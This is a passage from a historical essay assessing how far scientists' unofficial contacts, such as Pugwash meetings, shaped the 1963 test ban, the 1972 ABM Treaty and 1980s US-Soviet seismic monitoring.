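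The Federation of American Scientists noted that the United States had suggested unmanned stations in earlier negotiations, as a supplement to staffed ones. Khrushchev was also hearing from scientists by other routes. In a letter of 2 December 1961, published by Oregon State University (1961), the chemist Linus Pauling urged him to invite American and British seismologists to work with Soviet colleagues. The London meeting added a scheme that scientists from both sides had publicly endorsed.

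Nobody seems to have considered the conference a triumph at the time. In *Pugwash 1962*, Dyson (1962) called it large and formal, and reported that everyone who had also attended a smaller Pugwash meeting in Cambridge that August found the smaller one much more useful. If that is right, participants' impressions are a poor guide to which meetings produce ideas that reach governments.

### From the scientists to Khrushchev and Kennedy

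Khrushchev took up the idea three weeks after the conference. In *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), a private letter of 28 September, he named Pugwash as the source and offered to accept two or three automatic stations on the territory of each nuclear power. He also pointed out that prominent American scientists had approved of the scheme, and wrote, "So it appears that the scientists are already in agreement."

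The next day Kennedy asked Wiesner what the Pugwash scientists had said. Wiesner already had their statement and had started a study of how many stations the scheme would need. He guessed hundreds, then perhaps 50 to 200, and said that two or three would do no good. He thought some compulsory inspection would still be necessary. Kennedy gave much the same answer on 8 October in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, though he called the Pugwash suggestions interesting and worth intensive development. The British government agreed with the Americans. The Press' *A-Test Ban* (1962) reported Prime Minister Harold Macmillan's warning that the boxes could not replace verification and that someone might interfere with them.

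These documents show that within a month of the meeting, both leaders were discussing its proposal by name, which is the kind of evidence process tracing requires. Khrushchev's letter also corrects the chronology, because it shows that he was willing to accept the boxes before the Cuban missile crisis in late October 1962. Jacobson and Stein, writing in 1966 from the negotiating records and interviews, had found the first hints of a Soviet shift in early November and the first formal sign on 3 December, which made the shift look like a product of the crisis.

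It is less clear that the London meeting changed Khrushchev's mind. He credited the suggestion to two British scientists, Edward Bullard and William Penney, but Western officials understood that Soviet scientists had introduced it. Tamm had served on the Soviet panel in Geneva in 1958, and Riznichenko had taken part in later official technical talks. Their government may have used them to try out a concession it was already considering. If so, the idea would not have come from the meeting, though the meeting would still have been useful to Khrushchev because he could present the concession as something American scientists had endorsed.

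### Deadlock over numbers

The Soviet Union formally proposed the boxes on 3 December. A week later it named three sites and agreed that foreign staff could help deliver and replace the equipment. Jacobson and Stein consider this significant because Moscow had refused since November 1961 to admit any foreigners in connection with a test ban. On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy and offered two or three inspections a year. The letter "exhilarated" Kennedy, according to his aide Arthur Schlesinger.

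But the offer rested partly on a misunderstanding that a Pugwash friendship had helped create. In late October Wiesner had met Yevgeny Fedorov, a Soviet scientist he knew from Pugwash, and told him that if Moscow accepted a small number of inspections, Washington could probably lower its demand. Khrushchev concluded from reports of this conversation, and of another between diplomats, that three inspections would be enough. By his own account, he then persuaded the Soviet Council of Ministers to offer three. Jacobson and Stein say that Wiesner didn't intend to mislead anyone, though they had interviewed him and may be repeating his version. Some American scientists in London had also said privately that the West would be satisfied with very few inspections.

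Kennedy replied on 28 December that the American figure was eight to ten. He added that none of the three American signatories was a seismologist and that they had acted as private citizens. Official talks began in mid-January 1963. The negotiators agreed on three sites for automatic stations in each country, but the Americans wanted at least seven on Soviet territory and the Soviets refused to go above three. The Soviets also wanted agreement on the number of inspections before they would discuss how the visits would work. William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, objected that a country would have to save one or two inspections until late in the year to deter cheating, so a quota of three would leave only one for most of the year.

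Kennedy also had little room to give way. Republicans in Congress had set up a committee to oppose concessions, and the physicist Edward Teller wrote in a paper for the committee that accepting the Soviet terms would amount to a test ban without policing. The talks ended on 31 January. Khrushchev later said he felt betrayed and couldn't ask his colleagues for another concession after assuring them the first would be enough. The friendship between Wiesner and Fedorov therefore helped bring about the Soviet offer and then made its failure more damaging.

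### A treaty without black boxes

The black boxes were a way to verify a ban on underground tests, but the 1963 treaty did not ban those tests. It needed no stations on foreign soil and no inspectors. The treaty therefore did not use the black boxes, which is the main difficulty for any claim that Pugwash supplied the idea behind it.

The alternative, a partial ban, did not come from the London conference either. Eisenhower proposed banning only atmospheric tests in April 1959, and Kennedy and Macmillan offered a partial ban in September 1961. On 27 August 1962, a week before the conference opened, the West proposed a draft treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, outer space and the oceans, with no international control system. The 1963 treaty covered the same places. In his September letter, Khrushchev rejected such a ban unless underground tests also stopped while negotiations continued.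 By July 1963 he had dropped that condition.

At most, then, the boxes kept the two governments talking. That could have mattered if the talks built some trust, or if the leaders had to give up on a full ban before they would accept a partial one. But the talks also left Khrushchev feeling cheated, and the partial ban had been on offer throughout.

### Testimony and rival explanations

Rubinson's literature review cites people deeply involved in the negotiations who credited Pugwash directly. The most impressive are Wiesner and Glenn Seaborg. Seaborg chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American testing programme, so he had less reason than most to flatter disarmament meetings. Wiesner was a Pugwash veteran, so his account is open to the usual doubts about participants' testimony. Both men were well placed to know what was happening in Washington, but the black boxes most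 clearly affected the Soviet negotiating position, which neither could observe from the inside. Wiesner also thought in September 1962 that the proposal could reduce the need for inspections but not remove it.

The Cuban missile crisis is a stronger candidate for why the treaty came when it did. Jacobson and Stein report that most analysts considered it an important cause of the change in Soviet policy, perhaps the most important. As the crisis was ending, Khrushchev asked to continue discussing a prohibition of nuclear weapons and general disarmament, in a message of 28 October 1962 quoted in the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. In a letter of 19 December, he suggested that the end of the crisis had made it possible to solve the "far simpler question" of nuclear tests, according to a note published with Kennedy's reply. The crisis can't explain Khrushchev's earlier interest in the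 boxes, but it came before both his offer of inspections and his acceptance of a partial ban.

Public alarm at fallout better explains what the treaty covered. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll showered radioactive debris on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. By the end of 1962 the world's nuclear tests had released energy equal to more than 500 million tons of TNT. In *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, von Hippel (2025) describes how a survey of strontium in children's teeth in St. Louis heightened public concern, and he calls the treaty an environmental measure rather than an arms control one. He was speaking at a Pugwash meeting, where it would have been easy to credit Pugwash.

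Kennedy's October letter also cited fallout as a reason for a partial ban. But people had feared fallout for years while Moscow refused such a ban, so this fear alone can't explain why Khrushchev accepted one in 1963. The influence of fallout is also hard to separate from that of verification, because the tests that spread the most fallout were generally the easiest to detect from abroad.

Norman Cousins, the editor of the *Saturday Review*, carried private messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev. He could explain to each how the other saw the quarrel over inspections, which may have helped to repair the damage. The case for his influence has the same weakness as the case for Pugwash, since Cousins is himself a main source for what Khrushchev told him. If he did make the difference, that would be evidence that private messengers with access to leaders can matter, not that a conference can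 by supplying a technical idea.

Another explanation is that by then the treaty required both powers to give up little. Jacobson and Stein write that after the 1962 tests, which outnumbered those of any earlier year, both powers seemed to be losing interest in testing above ground because they had less to learn from it.

### What happened to testing

The treaty ended atmospheric testing by its three original parties, but France and China refused to sign, and both tested above ground later in the 1960s. For the nuclear powers that signed, the treaty mainly moved testing underground, which greatly reduced fallout but left them free to keep developing new warheads. The United States conducted underground tests on 13 September 1963, less than six weeks after the signing, and a treaty banning all tests did not open for signature until 1996.

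The black boxes themselves had at most a tiny effect on testing. During the January talks, Kennedy postponed the underground tests planned in Nevada. He lifted the suspension when the talks collapsed, and the first test followed on 8 February, 13 days after he announced the postponement.

### How much of the chain held

The London scientists only partly achieved the first step, producing an idea, because unmanned stations were already under discussion. They contributed a more definite design, signed by scientists from both sides.

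There is no reasonable doubt that the meeting's proposal reached governments. Three weeks later, one head of government recommended it to another in a letter, and few meetings of any kind have evidence like that.

The proposal probably changed Soviet negotiating tactics and may have made it easier for Khrushchev to offer inspections again, since he had by then agreed to admit foreigners to service the boxes. The proposal didn't persuade the US government that three inspections were enough.

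The London proposal changed a negotiating position, but that change did not lead to an agreement. Without the proposal, the governments would probably still have signed a partial ban at about the same time, because of the crisis, the fallout and a Western draft that was already written. Underground tests, which the boxes were meant to help stop, continued for decades, and American seismologists did not set up instruments near a Soviet test site until 1986.

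## Changing minds and reaching leaders: the 1972 limits on missile defence

Unlike the black boxes, the scientists' campaign against missile defence ended in a treaty that did much of what they had asked for. The campaign took eight years and left far fewer documents than the black boxes did. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed not to defend its whole territory against nuclear missiles. American scientists had been urging such limits on their Soviet colleagues since January 1964, at Pugwash conferences and in a smaller group that grew out of them. If those meetings helped, it was by persuading Soviet scientists, who then persuaded their leaders.

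### Why a defence can be dangerous

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) destroys an incoming missile or its warhead in flight. According to the strategic stability argument, ABMs can make a nuclear war both more destructive and more likely, even though they seem as if they could only save lives.

Suppose two rivals, A and B, have 100 missiles each, with one warhead apiece, and A builds a defence that can stop 20 warheads. B's planners can't test the defence, so they assume it could stop 60 and build 60 more missiles to be sure that 100 warheads still get through. If war comes and B fires all 160 missiles, 140 reach A, 40 more than if A had never built the defence. B can afford this response because missiles cost much less than the defences against them, as Rotblat told Spencer in *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994*.

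The other danger arises in a crisis. Suppose that each side still has 100 missiles, that a surprise attack by A would destroy 60 of B's on the ground, and that B would fire the rest at A's cities. Each warhead that lands kills a million people. Without a defence, A loses 40 million people if it strikes first and 100 million if it waits and B attacks. A leader who cared only about A's own dead would strike if the chance of an attack by B seemed higher than 40%. If A has a defence that stops 30 warheads, it loses 10 million people by striking first and 70 million if it waits and B attacks. The same leader would now strike if the chance of an attack seemed higher than about 14%. B's leader can work this out too, and so has more reason to fire before A does.

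The physicist Murray Gell-Mann reached both conclusions in the early 1960s while working on a classified study of defences for cities. In *Woods Hole; working on classified problems*, he recalls thinking that such defences could never seriously protect a population, because an enemy had so many ways to defeat them.

The argument does not apply to every defence. At a meeting in Moscow in December 1967, the Soviet academician A. A. Blagonravov said that if both sides could stop every missile, neither could hurt the other, but he added that no existing defence was completely effective. Wiesner, Kennedy's former science adviser, conceded at the same meeting that a defence might be useful if both countries had scrapped their missiles, since it could stop the few that one side had secretly kept. Both remarks appear in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' confidential record, *U.S.-Soviet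 Discussions*.

### An American idea

The argument originated outside Pugwash. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces the theory behind the argument to an American epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about a problem and its solution and who advise policymakers. Wiesner, a member of this community, had directed the staff of the Gaither study, a review of American defences under Eisenhower. The study convinced him that nobody could really protect the American people in a global nuclear war. Around 1960 he took part in a Harvard-MIT seminar on arms control. Evangelista lists Kissinger, the economist Thomas Schelling and the chemist Paul Doty among the other participants.

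In Adler's account, these experts belonged to several factions that allied against their intellectual and political rivals. The American government then chose their theory as the basis for negotiating with Moscow, and the theory spread to the Soviet Union. If that is right, Soviet officials would have heard the argument in formal talks even if no scientist had raised it at a conference. Pugwash could still have brought the argument to Moscow earlier, or through people Soviet leaders were more likely to believe.

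Gell-Mann says that even in Washington very few people read his study, because it was highly classified, and that it had little influence. In January 1964 he made the argument at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India.

### Millionshchikov changes his mind

Gell-Mann presented a paper there with Carl Kaysen, who had just left his White House job as deputy to the national security adviser, and Jack Ruina, who had run the Pentagon's advanced research agency. As a courtesy, they showed the paper to the Soviet delegation before presenting it. The delegation was led by Mikhail Millionshchikov, the vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, who in 1972 would credit Pugwash with six treaties.

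The two groups met for breakfast the next morning. According to Gell-Mann, in *Meeting Millionshchikov*, nobody spoke until they had finished their coffee. Millionshchikov then recalled Niels Bohr's remark that a correct theory in physics now had to be crazy, and said that by this standard the American paper did very well: "It is completely crazy." People in Moscow, he said, often asked him what Soviet scientists could do to protect them from American missiles. A Soviet government that refused to defend them would not get a single vote at the next election. (The Americans tried not to laugh too loudly.)

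That summer Gell-Mann attended a physics conference at Dubna, near Moscow. Millionshchikov, who worked in a different field and had no part in the programme, searched the cafeteria until he found him. In *Millionshchikov's message to me*, Gell-Mann recalls that Millionshchikov asked about the paper, said "Well, it's not so crazy", and walked out. Gell-Mann believed Millionshchikov had made the trip only to deliver this message.

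Rotblat told Spencer that Millionshchikov changed his mind more slowly, and that in India he only listened and explained the Soviet view. At a conference in Venice the following year, Millionshchikov asked for more detail on how missile defences would affect the arms race. Rotblat inferred that Millionshchikov was now arguing the American side with his government and its generals, and wanted answers to their objections. In Rotblat's account, Millionshchikov fully accepted the American position only later.

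Both men were speaking about thirty years after the events, and Rotblat dated the Indian conference to 1965. Their accounts are compatible if "not so crazy" meant only that Millionshchikov would now take the argument seriously. Both say Millionshchikov started out as a sceptic, so their accounts are fairly good evidence of persuasion.

But Rotblat also told Spencer that officials such as Millionshchikov more or less presented the official view. If so, Millionshchikov's mockery in January may have reflected the government's position rather than his own, and his trip to Dubna may show that the position was softening. American officials had also begun making the same case to Soviet diplomats in January 1964, so the paper wasn't the only possible cause.

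The scientists had other chances to talk that year, partly because of a smaller Soviet-American study group. Kubbig (1998), in *Kommunikatoren im Kalten Krieg*, traces the idea for the group to the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow. Two American scientists who knew Millionshchikov credited his change of mind to informal meetings between January and late 1964. Those meetings depended on acquaintances first made at Pugwash, because the scientists had almost no other opportunities to meet when the conferences began.

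### Inside the Soviet government

*On Libya Antimissile defense* (Timerbaev, 2023), a Soviet diplomat's memoir, shows how the American appeals moved through the bureaucracy in Moscow. Timerbaev recalls working in the Foreign Ministry under Kirill Novikov, who thought it virtually impossible to build an effective defence of the whole country and expected any attempt to provoke the Americans into building more offensive weapons. But the leadership held what Timerbaev calls the "naively simple" view that defence was good and offence was evil. The Soviet Union had intercepted a ballistic missile in 1961, before the Americans did, and was building a system around Moscow.

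As far as Timerbaev knew, the first American appeal came on 16 January 1964, when Foster, of the American arms control agency, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, spoke to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Other appeals reached a deputy foreign minister and well-known Soviet scholars who took part in Pugwash. Novikov told Timerbaev to collect these appeals. In late 1965 or early 1966, when the file was thick enough, Timerbaev took a proposal to Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister. Gromyko signed a note asking the Communist Party's Central Committee to order a study of the whole problem, but crossed out the three-month deadline.

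The note caused an uproar. Aleksandr Shchukin, a leading advocate of the Soviet ABM programme, summoned Timerbaev to the Kremlin several times and asked him sarcastically how anyone could forbid defence. Even so, on 18 March 1966 Moscow instructed Dobrynin to find out whether Washington would agree to limit ABMs and offensive weapons together. Foster was unenthusiastic about combining the two.

Timerbaev's account is good evidence that the scientists' views reached the government, because it traces their conversations into a ministry file and the file to the minister. But the file also held the official American appeals, and Timerbaev doesn't say which of these sources mattered. Without Pugwash the file would have been thinner and Novikov might have waited longer, but he already agreed with the scientists. Timerbaev was also writing some forty years later, about an episode in which his own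 ministry turned out to be right.

Evangelista has made the most detailed case that the scientists affected the decision. For his 1999 book, *Unarmed Forces*, he used the archives of the Academy of Sciences, the Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry. According to the publisher's summary, he concludes that campaigners working across borders were at times crucial in shaping Soviet policy. Evangelista and colleagues have since noted that even the Soviet participants in Pugwash did not at first accept the logic of mutual deterrence, and that the American participants worked hard to persuade them.

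Rani Martin, who re-examined this evidence in 2022, describes how Evangelista connects the scientists to the leaders. Soviet Pugwash participants and their superiors had access to the small group that decided arms control policy, including the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and the premier, Alexei Kosygin. The government followed what was said at Pugwash, and Soviet officials later used the scientists' argument in public and in private talks with the Americans.

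Most of this evidence shows that the scientists had the opportunity to influence their leaders, but very little of it records them doing so. *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* (Russian Peace and Democracy, 1994), a set of notes from a conversation with Evangelista, reports that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope. Soviet officials may also have adopted the argument because their American counterparts spoke in those terms. *Arms Control Physics* (von Hippel, 1989) states more confidently that Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, who ran the Soviet fusion programme, helped persuade their government. Artsimovich plausibly did, since Rotblat remembered him openly contradicting the official line.

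### The disagreements of 1967

In June 1967 Kosygin met President Johnson and McNamara at Glassboro, New Jersey. McNamara raised ABMs, and Kosygin opposed limiting them. His opposition, more than three years after the breakfast in Udaipur, weakens the claim that the scientists had converted the leadership. Gell-Mann, in *Talks about banning anti-ballistic missile systems*, says only that the idea had "caught hold a little bit" in both governments by then.

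Still, Dobrynin's instructions of March 1966 show that the Soviet government was already willing to discuss limits in private. Kosygin may have been defending ABMs in principle, or he may have objected to limiting them while the Americans kept their lead in offensive missiles.

By this time Soviet participants were also disagreeing with each other at Pugwash. At a 1967 conference, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limiting ABMs and a Soviet military official argued against it. Martin, citing Evangelista's research, reports that the disagreement attracted political leaders' attention.

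The study group met in Moscow from 28 to 30 December, and Doty and Millionshchikov co-chaired it. Artsimovich and Shchukin were at the table, so the Americans could argue directly with one of the chief defenders of the Soviet programme. Other Soviets, some of them officials, listened from the back of the room.

Doty argued that each side had to make cautious assumptions about what the other was building, and therefore often overreacted. George Rathjens gave the Soviets an American example. The United States was putting several warheads on each new missile in response to Soviet ABMs, he said, and this might well be an overreaction. Ruina said that Soviet policy had also helped cause Washington's recent decision to build a light defence, officially against China. American opponents of ABMs had difficulty winning the argument at home while the Soviet Union might be building its own.

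Shchukin was not persuaded. He still held that defence was perfectly moral and refused to blame it for improvements in offensive missiles. But he found it "interesting and hopeful" that the Americans would now discuss both kinds of weapon together. V. M. Khvostov, another Soviet participant, welcomed the same change and said the Americans had talked very differently in Udaipur. The Soviets' agenda for the meeting included ways of reducing ABM systems and "keeping them thin".

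Kubbig credits Pugwash and the study group with helping bring about a "radical change" in the Moscow leadership's position on ABMs. The record of this meeting suggests that bargaining mattered as well as persuasion. The Soviets had become willing to discuss limits on defence, and the Americans had stopped treating defence separately, as Dobrynin had proposed in 1966. Wiesner said the American government was already willing to hold official talks on this basis, so the scientists probably did not cause the American change.

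Kubbig also finds that the sources show the limits of Pugwash as a forum, and the December discussions illustrate some of them. Doty regretted that the two groups had not been in very close contact for three years, a period that included Novikov's initiative in the Foreign Ministry. Discussion of the Vietnam War took up the whole second day and part of the third. Millionshchikov could not imagine an arms agreement while the war threatened to cause a military confrontation. When Doty asked at what level the Soviet Union would stop adding to its forces, Millionshchikov replied with general remarks about confidence between the two countries. The Americans could therefore explain their argument at length, but they learned little about Soviet plans.

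### The treaty

Shortly before 1 July 1968, Johnson and Kosygin agreed to negotiate limits on offensive and defensive weapons. The Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed the talks until late 1969. By then Kissinger, who had spent much of the Moscow meeting explaining American policy in Vietnam, was Nixon's national security adviser.

The treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two ABM sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles. A 1974 amendment reduced this to one site each. The United States chose to defend missiles in North Dakota, and the Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow.

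Gell-Mann regards defending a missile base as stabilising, because it protects a country's ability to retaliate. In the invented crisis, suppose only B has a defence, and it guards B's missiles so that 70 survive A's attack instead of 40. A would then lose 70 million people by striking first, and would be better off doing so only if it thought an attack by B was at least 70% likely. The Soviet Union chose to defend a city, which is the kind of defence the American scientists had warned about. Soviet leaders evidently did not accept the whole argument, or did not let it override their wish to protect the capital.

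The American government had more than one reason for signing the 1972 treaty. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and advantage over the Soviet Union at the same time.

### Martin's test of the evidence

Martin used the case to test six claims that people make for unofficial dialogues:

| Claim | Evidence from this case |
|---|---|
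| Dialogues generate new policy ideas | None |
| They change participants' policy preferences | Strong |
| Those preferences would not have changed otherwise | Weak |
| Participants change policy by relaying ideas to governments | Weak |
| Dialogues share information and build relationships | None for information, strong for relationships |
| They advance solutions that both sides can accept | Weak |

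The "strong" rating for changed preferences depends heavily on Millionshchikov. Martin infers that other Soviet scientists probably changed their minds too, since so few records of their views survive. That is reasonable, but we can't tell from one well-documented case how many others there were, and people may remember Millionshchikov because his change of mind was so striking.

It is also uncertain whether the Soviet scientists would have changed their minds without the meetings. Some Soviet citizens came to oppose ABMs by thinking about the technology and reading American articles, without attending Pugwash. Martin thinks meetings were more persuasive than articles, because Americans writing for other Americans discussed American interests, while at a meeting they could explain why a limit would also benefit the Soviet Union. The Soviet scientists could raise objections and had reason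 to believe the Americans were sincere. Evangelista considered the citizens who changed their minds without the meetings unusually independent and critical, so they are a poor guide to how an official like Millionshchikov would have reacted.

### Other reasons for Moscow to agree

Soviet leaders might have agreed to limit ABMs simply because they no longer expected them to work. Novikov had concluded this early, and Martin points to failed projects and unfavourable internal assessments. In that case, they would have lost almost nothing by giving up a nationwide defence, whether or not anyone had explained strategic stability to them.

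Soviet leaders had not given up on every kind of defence, however. An agreed statement accompanying the treaty provided that if either side created ABM systems based on "other physical principles", the two governments would discuss limits on them. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Disarmament in History and at Present* explains that Soviet engineers were then developing a powerful laser in Kazakhstan that they hoped would provide an effective defence. This suggests that Soviet leaders doubted interceptor missiles more than they feared defence itself. If they had fully accepted the scientists' argument, they would have had reason to rule out lasers too, though they might also have wanted to keep the option in case the Americans built one.

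Brezhnev and Kosygin also wanted an arms control success. Evangelista accepts that this was an important motive, but neither he nor Martin thinks it was enough by itself. Leaders who wanted an agreement could have looked for one that didn't limit a promising weapon. If they had already given up on the weapon, the two motives together would explain the treaty even if the scientists had no influence.

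The third possibility is that Soviet leaders learned the argument from American officials. Foster, McNamara and later the American negotiators all had chances to make it, and Timerbaev's file shows that the Foreign Ministry was keeping track of it. The best reason to think the scientists also had an influence is that Soviet leaders had more reason to distrust an American defence secretary than their own Academy of Sciences. Evangelista notes that respect for scientists in the Soviet Union gave them privileged access to its leaders, while American scientists had to compete with other groups.

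Martin considers it about equally likely that the leaders had lost faith in the technology and would have agreed anyway, or that they were still somewhat optimistic and the scientists' advice was crucial. The formula for counterfactual influence can use this even split, though the other figures here are invented. Suppose the chance of a treaty was 80% with the scientists' advocacy. Without it, the chance was also 80% if the leaders had lost faith, but only 30% if the leaders were still hopeful. The average chance without the scientists is then 55%, so their influence is 25 percentage points. If American officials would also have had an even chance of persuading hopeful leaders equally well without the scientists, the scientists' influence falls to 12.5 points.

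Even the lower figure would be a lot to achieve with a few conferences a year. But it reflects persuasion at a time when leaders were already disposed to act and outside advice could tip the decision. Martin explains the scientists' success in a similar way, and also emphasises their access to leaders and their long acquaintance with each other. The case gives little reason to expect the same result when leaders are determined to build a weapon or won't listen to their scientists.

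### Fewer defences, more warheads

Gell-Mann believes the treaty spared both countries much expense and instability. Martin thinks it had only a small direct effect on the arms race, because by 1972 neither government had plans for a defence against a full-scale attack by the other. The United States declared its North Dakota site operational in September 1975, and Congress voted almost immediately to close it. The vote fits Martin's view, but the treaty may itself have made the site hardly worth keeping by allowing only one.

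The Soviet stockpile of nuclear warheads continued to grow rapidly after 1972. The agreement on offensive weapons signed alongside the treaty limited missile launchers, but either side could still put more warheads on each missile. For example, a country with 100 launchers and three warheads on each missile would have 300 warheads without breaking the limit. Wiesner had raised this difficulty in Moscow in 1967, when he asked whether a missile with several warheads should count the same as a missile with one, but he thought counting launchers was the only feasible method.

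Multiple warheads also show why timing mattered. The Americans had justified them as a way to get past Soviet defences, but kept them after the treaty limited those defences. At the Moscow meeting, Ruina had compared the arms race to a ratchet, which can move forward but not back. An agreement in 1964, before the Americans had developed multiple warheads, might have removed much of the reason for building them.

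The treaty probably did more for relations between the two governments. It was part of their first agreement to limit strategic weapons, and it gave later negotiators a shared way of talking about deterrence, even if Soviet leaders privately believed only some of it. This may have made war less likely without reducing the number of weapons, but nobody can measure how much less likely.

The limits on missile defence lasted thirty years. During the 1990s a small group of missile defence supporters in the US Congress, especially the Senate, pressed to abandon them. *The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in a Russian Perspective* (2011) dates the American announcement of withdrawal to 13 December 2001, and the treaty ended in 2002, over Russian objections. By then the US government no longer agreed with the American scientists who had helped persuade Moscow that missile defences were dangerous.

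## Joint experiments and deals: American and Soviet physicists, 1983 to 1993

Scientists who opposed missile defence in the 1960s had only arguments to offer their governments, but in the 1980s American and Soviet physicists began to offer demonstrations as well. In 1986 they set up earthquake recorders near a Soviet nuclear test site, and in 1989 they measured the radiation from a Soviet warhead at sea. In 1991 a conversation during a break in one of their workshops led to a deal that turned 500 tons of Soviet bomb uranium into reactor fuel.

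Three of the participants, von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, wrote the fullest recent account, *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (*Physics Today*, July 2026). Soviet records confirm many of the events it describes. Those records and historians of the period also point to reasons for the Soviet decisions that had little to do with scientists.

### Velikhov's two roles

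In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a proposed defence against nuclear missiles that would operate partly from space. Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, responded by organising the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat. American scientists had once persuaded their Soviet colleagues to oppose missile defence, and the committee wrote to ask whether they had changed their minds. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) replied that it had not, and the two groups began to visit each other.

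Velikhov also advised the Soviet government. He told Spencer, in *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997*, that he had started under Brezhnev and that in 1979 he helped stop a Soviet proposal for a missile shield in orbit. He accompanied Mikhail Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984 and became a close adviser when Gorbachev took power the following March. In *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control PART3* (Kurokawa and von Hippel, 2021), von Hippel recalls that the Americans hoped their Soviet counterparts were influential but had never heard of Gorbachev.

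Velikhov could take an American proposal straight to the Soviet leader, so proposals reached the Soviet leadership much more easily than they had through Pugwash in the 1960s. But he often failed to get what he asked for. On 7 February 1987 he proposed letting Americans visit Sary Shagan, a test site in Kazakhstan where the Pentagon said the Soviet Union had lasers that could attack satellites. The Central Committee refused five days later. According to Kremlin papers used in *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010), it refused because the visitors would have seen how old the equipment was. Velikhov took Americans there in 1989, and an American weapons expert who was shown pictures of the lasers called them "toys".

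### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

On 30 July 1985 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons for the rest of the year, and longer if the United States joined in. The Reagan administration refused, saying that it needed to test new warheads and that nobody could verify such a moratorium. In October, at a conference in Copenhagen, Velikhov suggested that private groups verify it, using a laboratory that he said they could set up without anyone's permission.

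Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, independently had a similar idea. In Columbia University's *Thomas C. Cochran Oral History* (2026), he recalls wanting to put seismic stations around the American test site in Nevada. A colleague suggested doing it in both countries, since no funder would pay for a project that seemed to favour Moscow. In January 1986 Cochran drafted identical letters to Reagan and Gorbachev. A Soviet diplomat insisted that both letters call on Washington to join the moratorium, which ended that plan. Cochran then presented the idea to a Soviet delegation at a meeting in Virginia and discussed it there with von Hippel. In April von Hippel went to Moscow and proposed a workshop to Velikhov.

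Three Western groups attended the workshop in May. *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (von Hippel, 2013) explains that only one could go ahead because the other two depended on Washington. A US Geological Survey seismologist would have needed the administration's approval, and an international group of parliamentarians would proceed only if the United States joined the moratorium. The third group, the NRDC, signed an agreement with Velikhov within days and raised half a million dollars from each of three foundations. Its team began setting up the first station on 9 July.

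Participants describe the Soviet permission as a gamble. Velikhov told von Hippel that many Politburo members reacted badly to the project. By his account, when Gorbachev asked whether it should continue, Velikhov apologised and said the Americans had already arrived. Cochran says that Velikhov never got all the permissions he needed.

The official record shows a more deliberate decision. The CPSU Central Committee's *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986), dated 9 July, approved the stations, put Velikhov in charge of the Soviet side and told the propaganda department to arrange television coverage. It cited a memo of 25 June from senior officials, including the foreign and defence ministers, so these officials were considering the project before the team reached Moscow on 3 July. The two versions are compatible if the Politburo hesitated and then gave in. The Americans' arrival with 20 tons of equipment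 may have hurried the decision, but Soviet leaders also expected good publicity. Jonathan Berger, who led the American seismologists, said at the time in the Los Angeles Times' *Seismology Experts* that the Soviets probably had more than scientific reasons, but that the experiments could still be valuable.

The Soviet military had strongly opposed the project, and the agreement required the team to turn off its instruments if nuclear testing resumed. The stations could therefore help confirm that the Soviet Union had stopped testing, but the team could not count on using them to measure Soviet tests.

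The joint experiments produced useful science. Seismologists set off chemical explosions near both countries' test sites and found that the hard rock in Kazakhstan carried the signal much better than the softer ground in Nevada. This mattered because Washington had accused Moscow of exceeding a 150-kiloton limit on underground tests. If a Soviet test produced twice as strong a signal as an equally large test in Nevada, and the signal were proportional to the size of the explosion, an analyst who used Nevada as a guide would mistake a legal 100-kiloton Soviet test for an illegal 200-kiloton one. Velikhov told Spencer that the difference in rock explained the accusations.

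### From a vote in the House to the end of testing

Christopher Paine, an aide to Representative Edward Markey, attended the Moscow workshop and then used the stations to win votes for Markey's measure to stop American tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviet Union did the same. In Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History*, Paine describes putting up a display in a lobby that members passed through on their way to vote. The House passed the measure in August 1986, though even test-ban campaigners had given it no chance.

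But the measure also had a large movement behind it. In June 1982 about a million people had gathered in New York to demand a freeze in the nuclear arms race, and the House had later passed a freeze resolution. Paine had been the movement's legislative strategist, and he and his colleagues chose to pursue the freeze on testing separately. Markey would probably have brought a similar measure to a vote without the seismometers, but they gave undecided members an answer to the objection that nobody could verify a ban. It is uncertain whether that changed enough votes to matter, because the main account of the display's effect comes from the man who put it up.

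The House vote did not stop any tests. The Senate would not agree to the measure, though Reagan accepted a staged return to test-ban negotiations as a compromise. In Moscow, Zaykov, Sokolov and colleagues (1986) proposed on 8 December that the Soviet Union resume testing after the first American test of 1987. That test came in February. The Soviets resumed later that month and told the American monitors to keep their equipment off for at least three days, according to Papers Past's *Soviets to resume N-testing*. They had conducted 16 tests by mid-September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium*. The moratorium may therefore have only delayed some of the tests it seemed to prevent.

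Congress finally forced a halt in 1992. The law allowed at most 15 more tests for safety and reliability before the end of September 1996. President George H. W. Bush decided shortly before an election not to veto it. The Clinton administration concluded that it needed none of the 15 tests and went on to negotiate the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is still not in force. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since September 1992.

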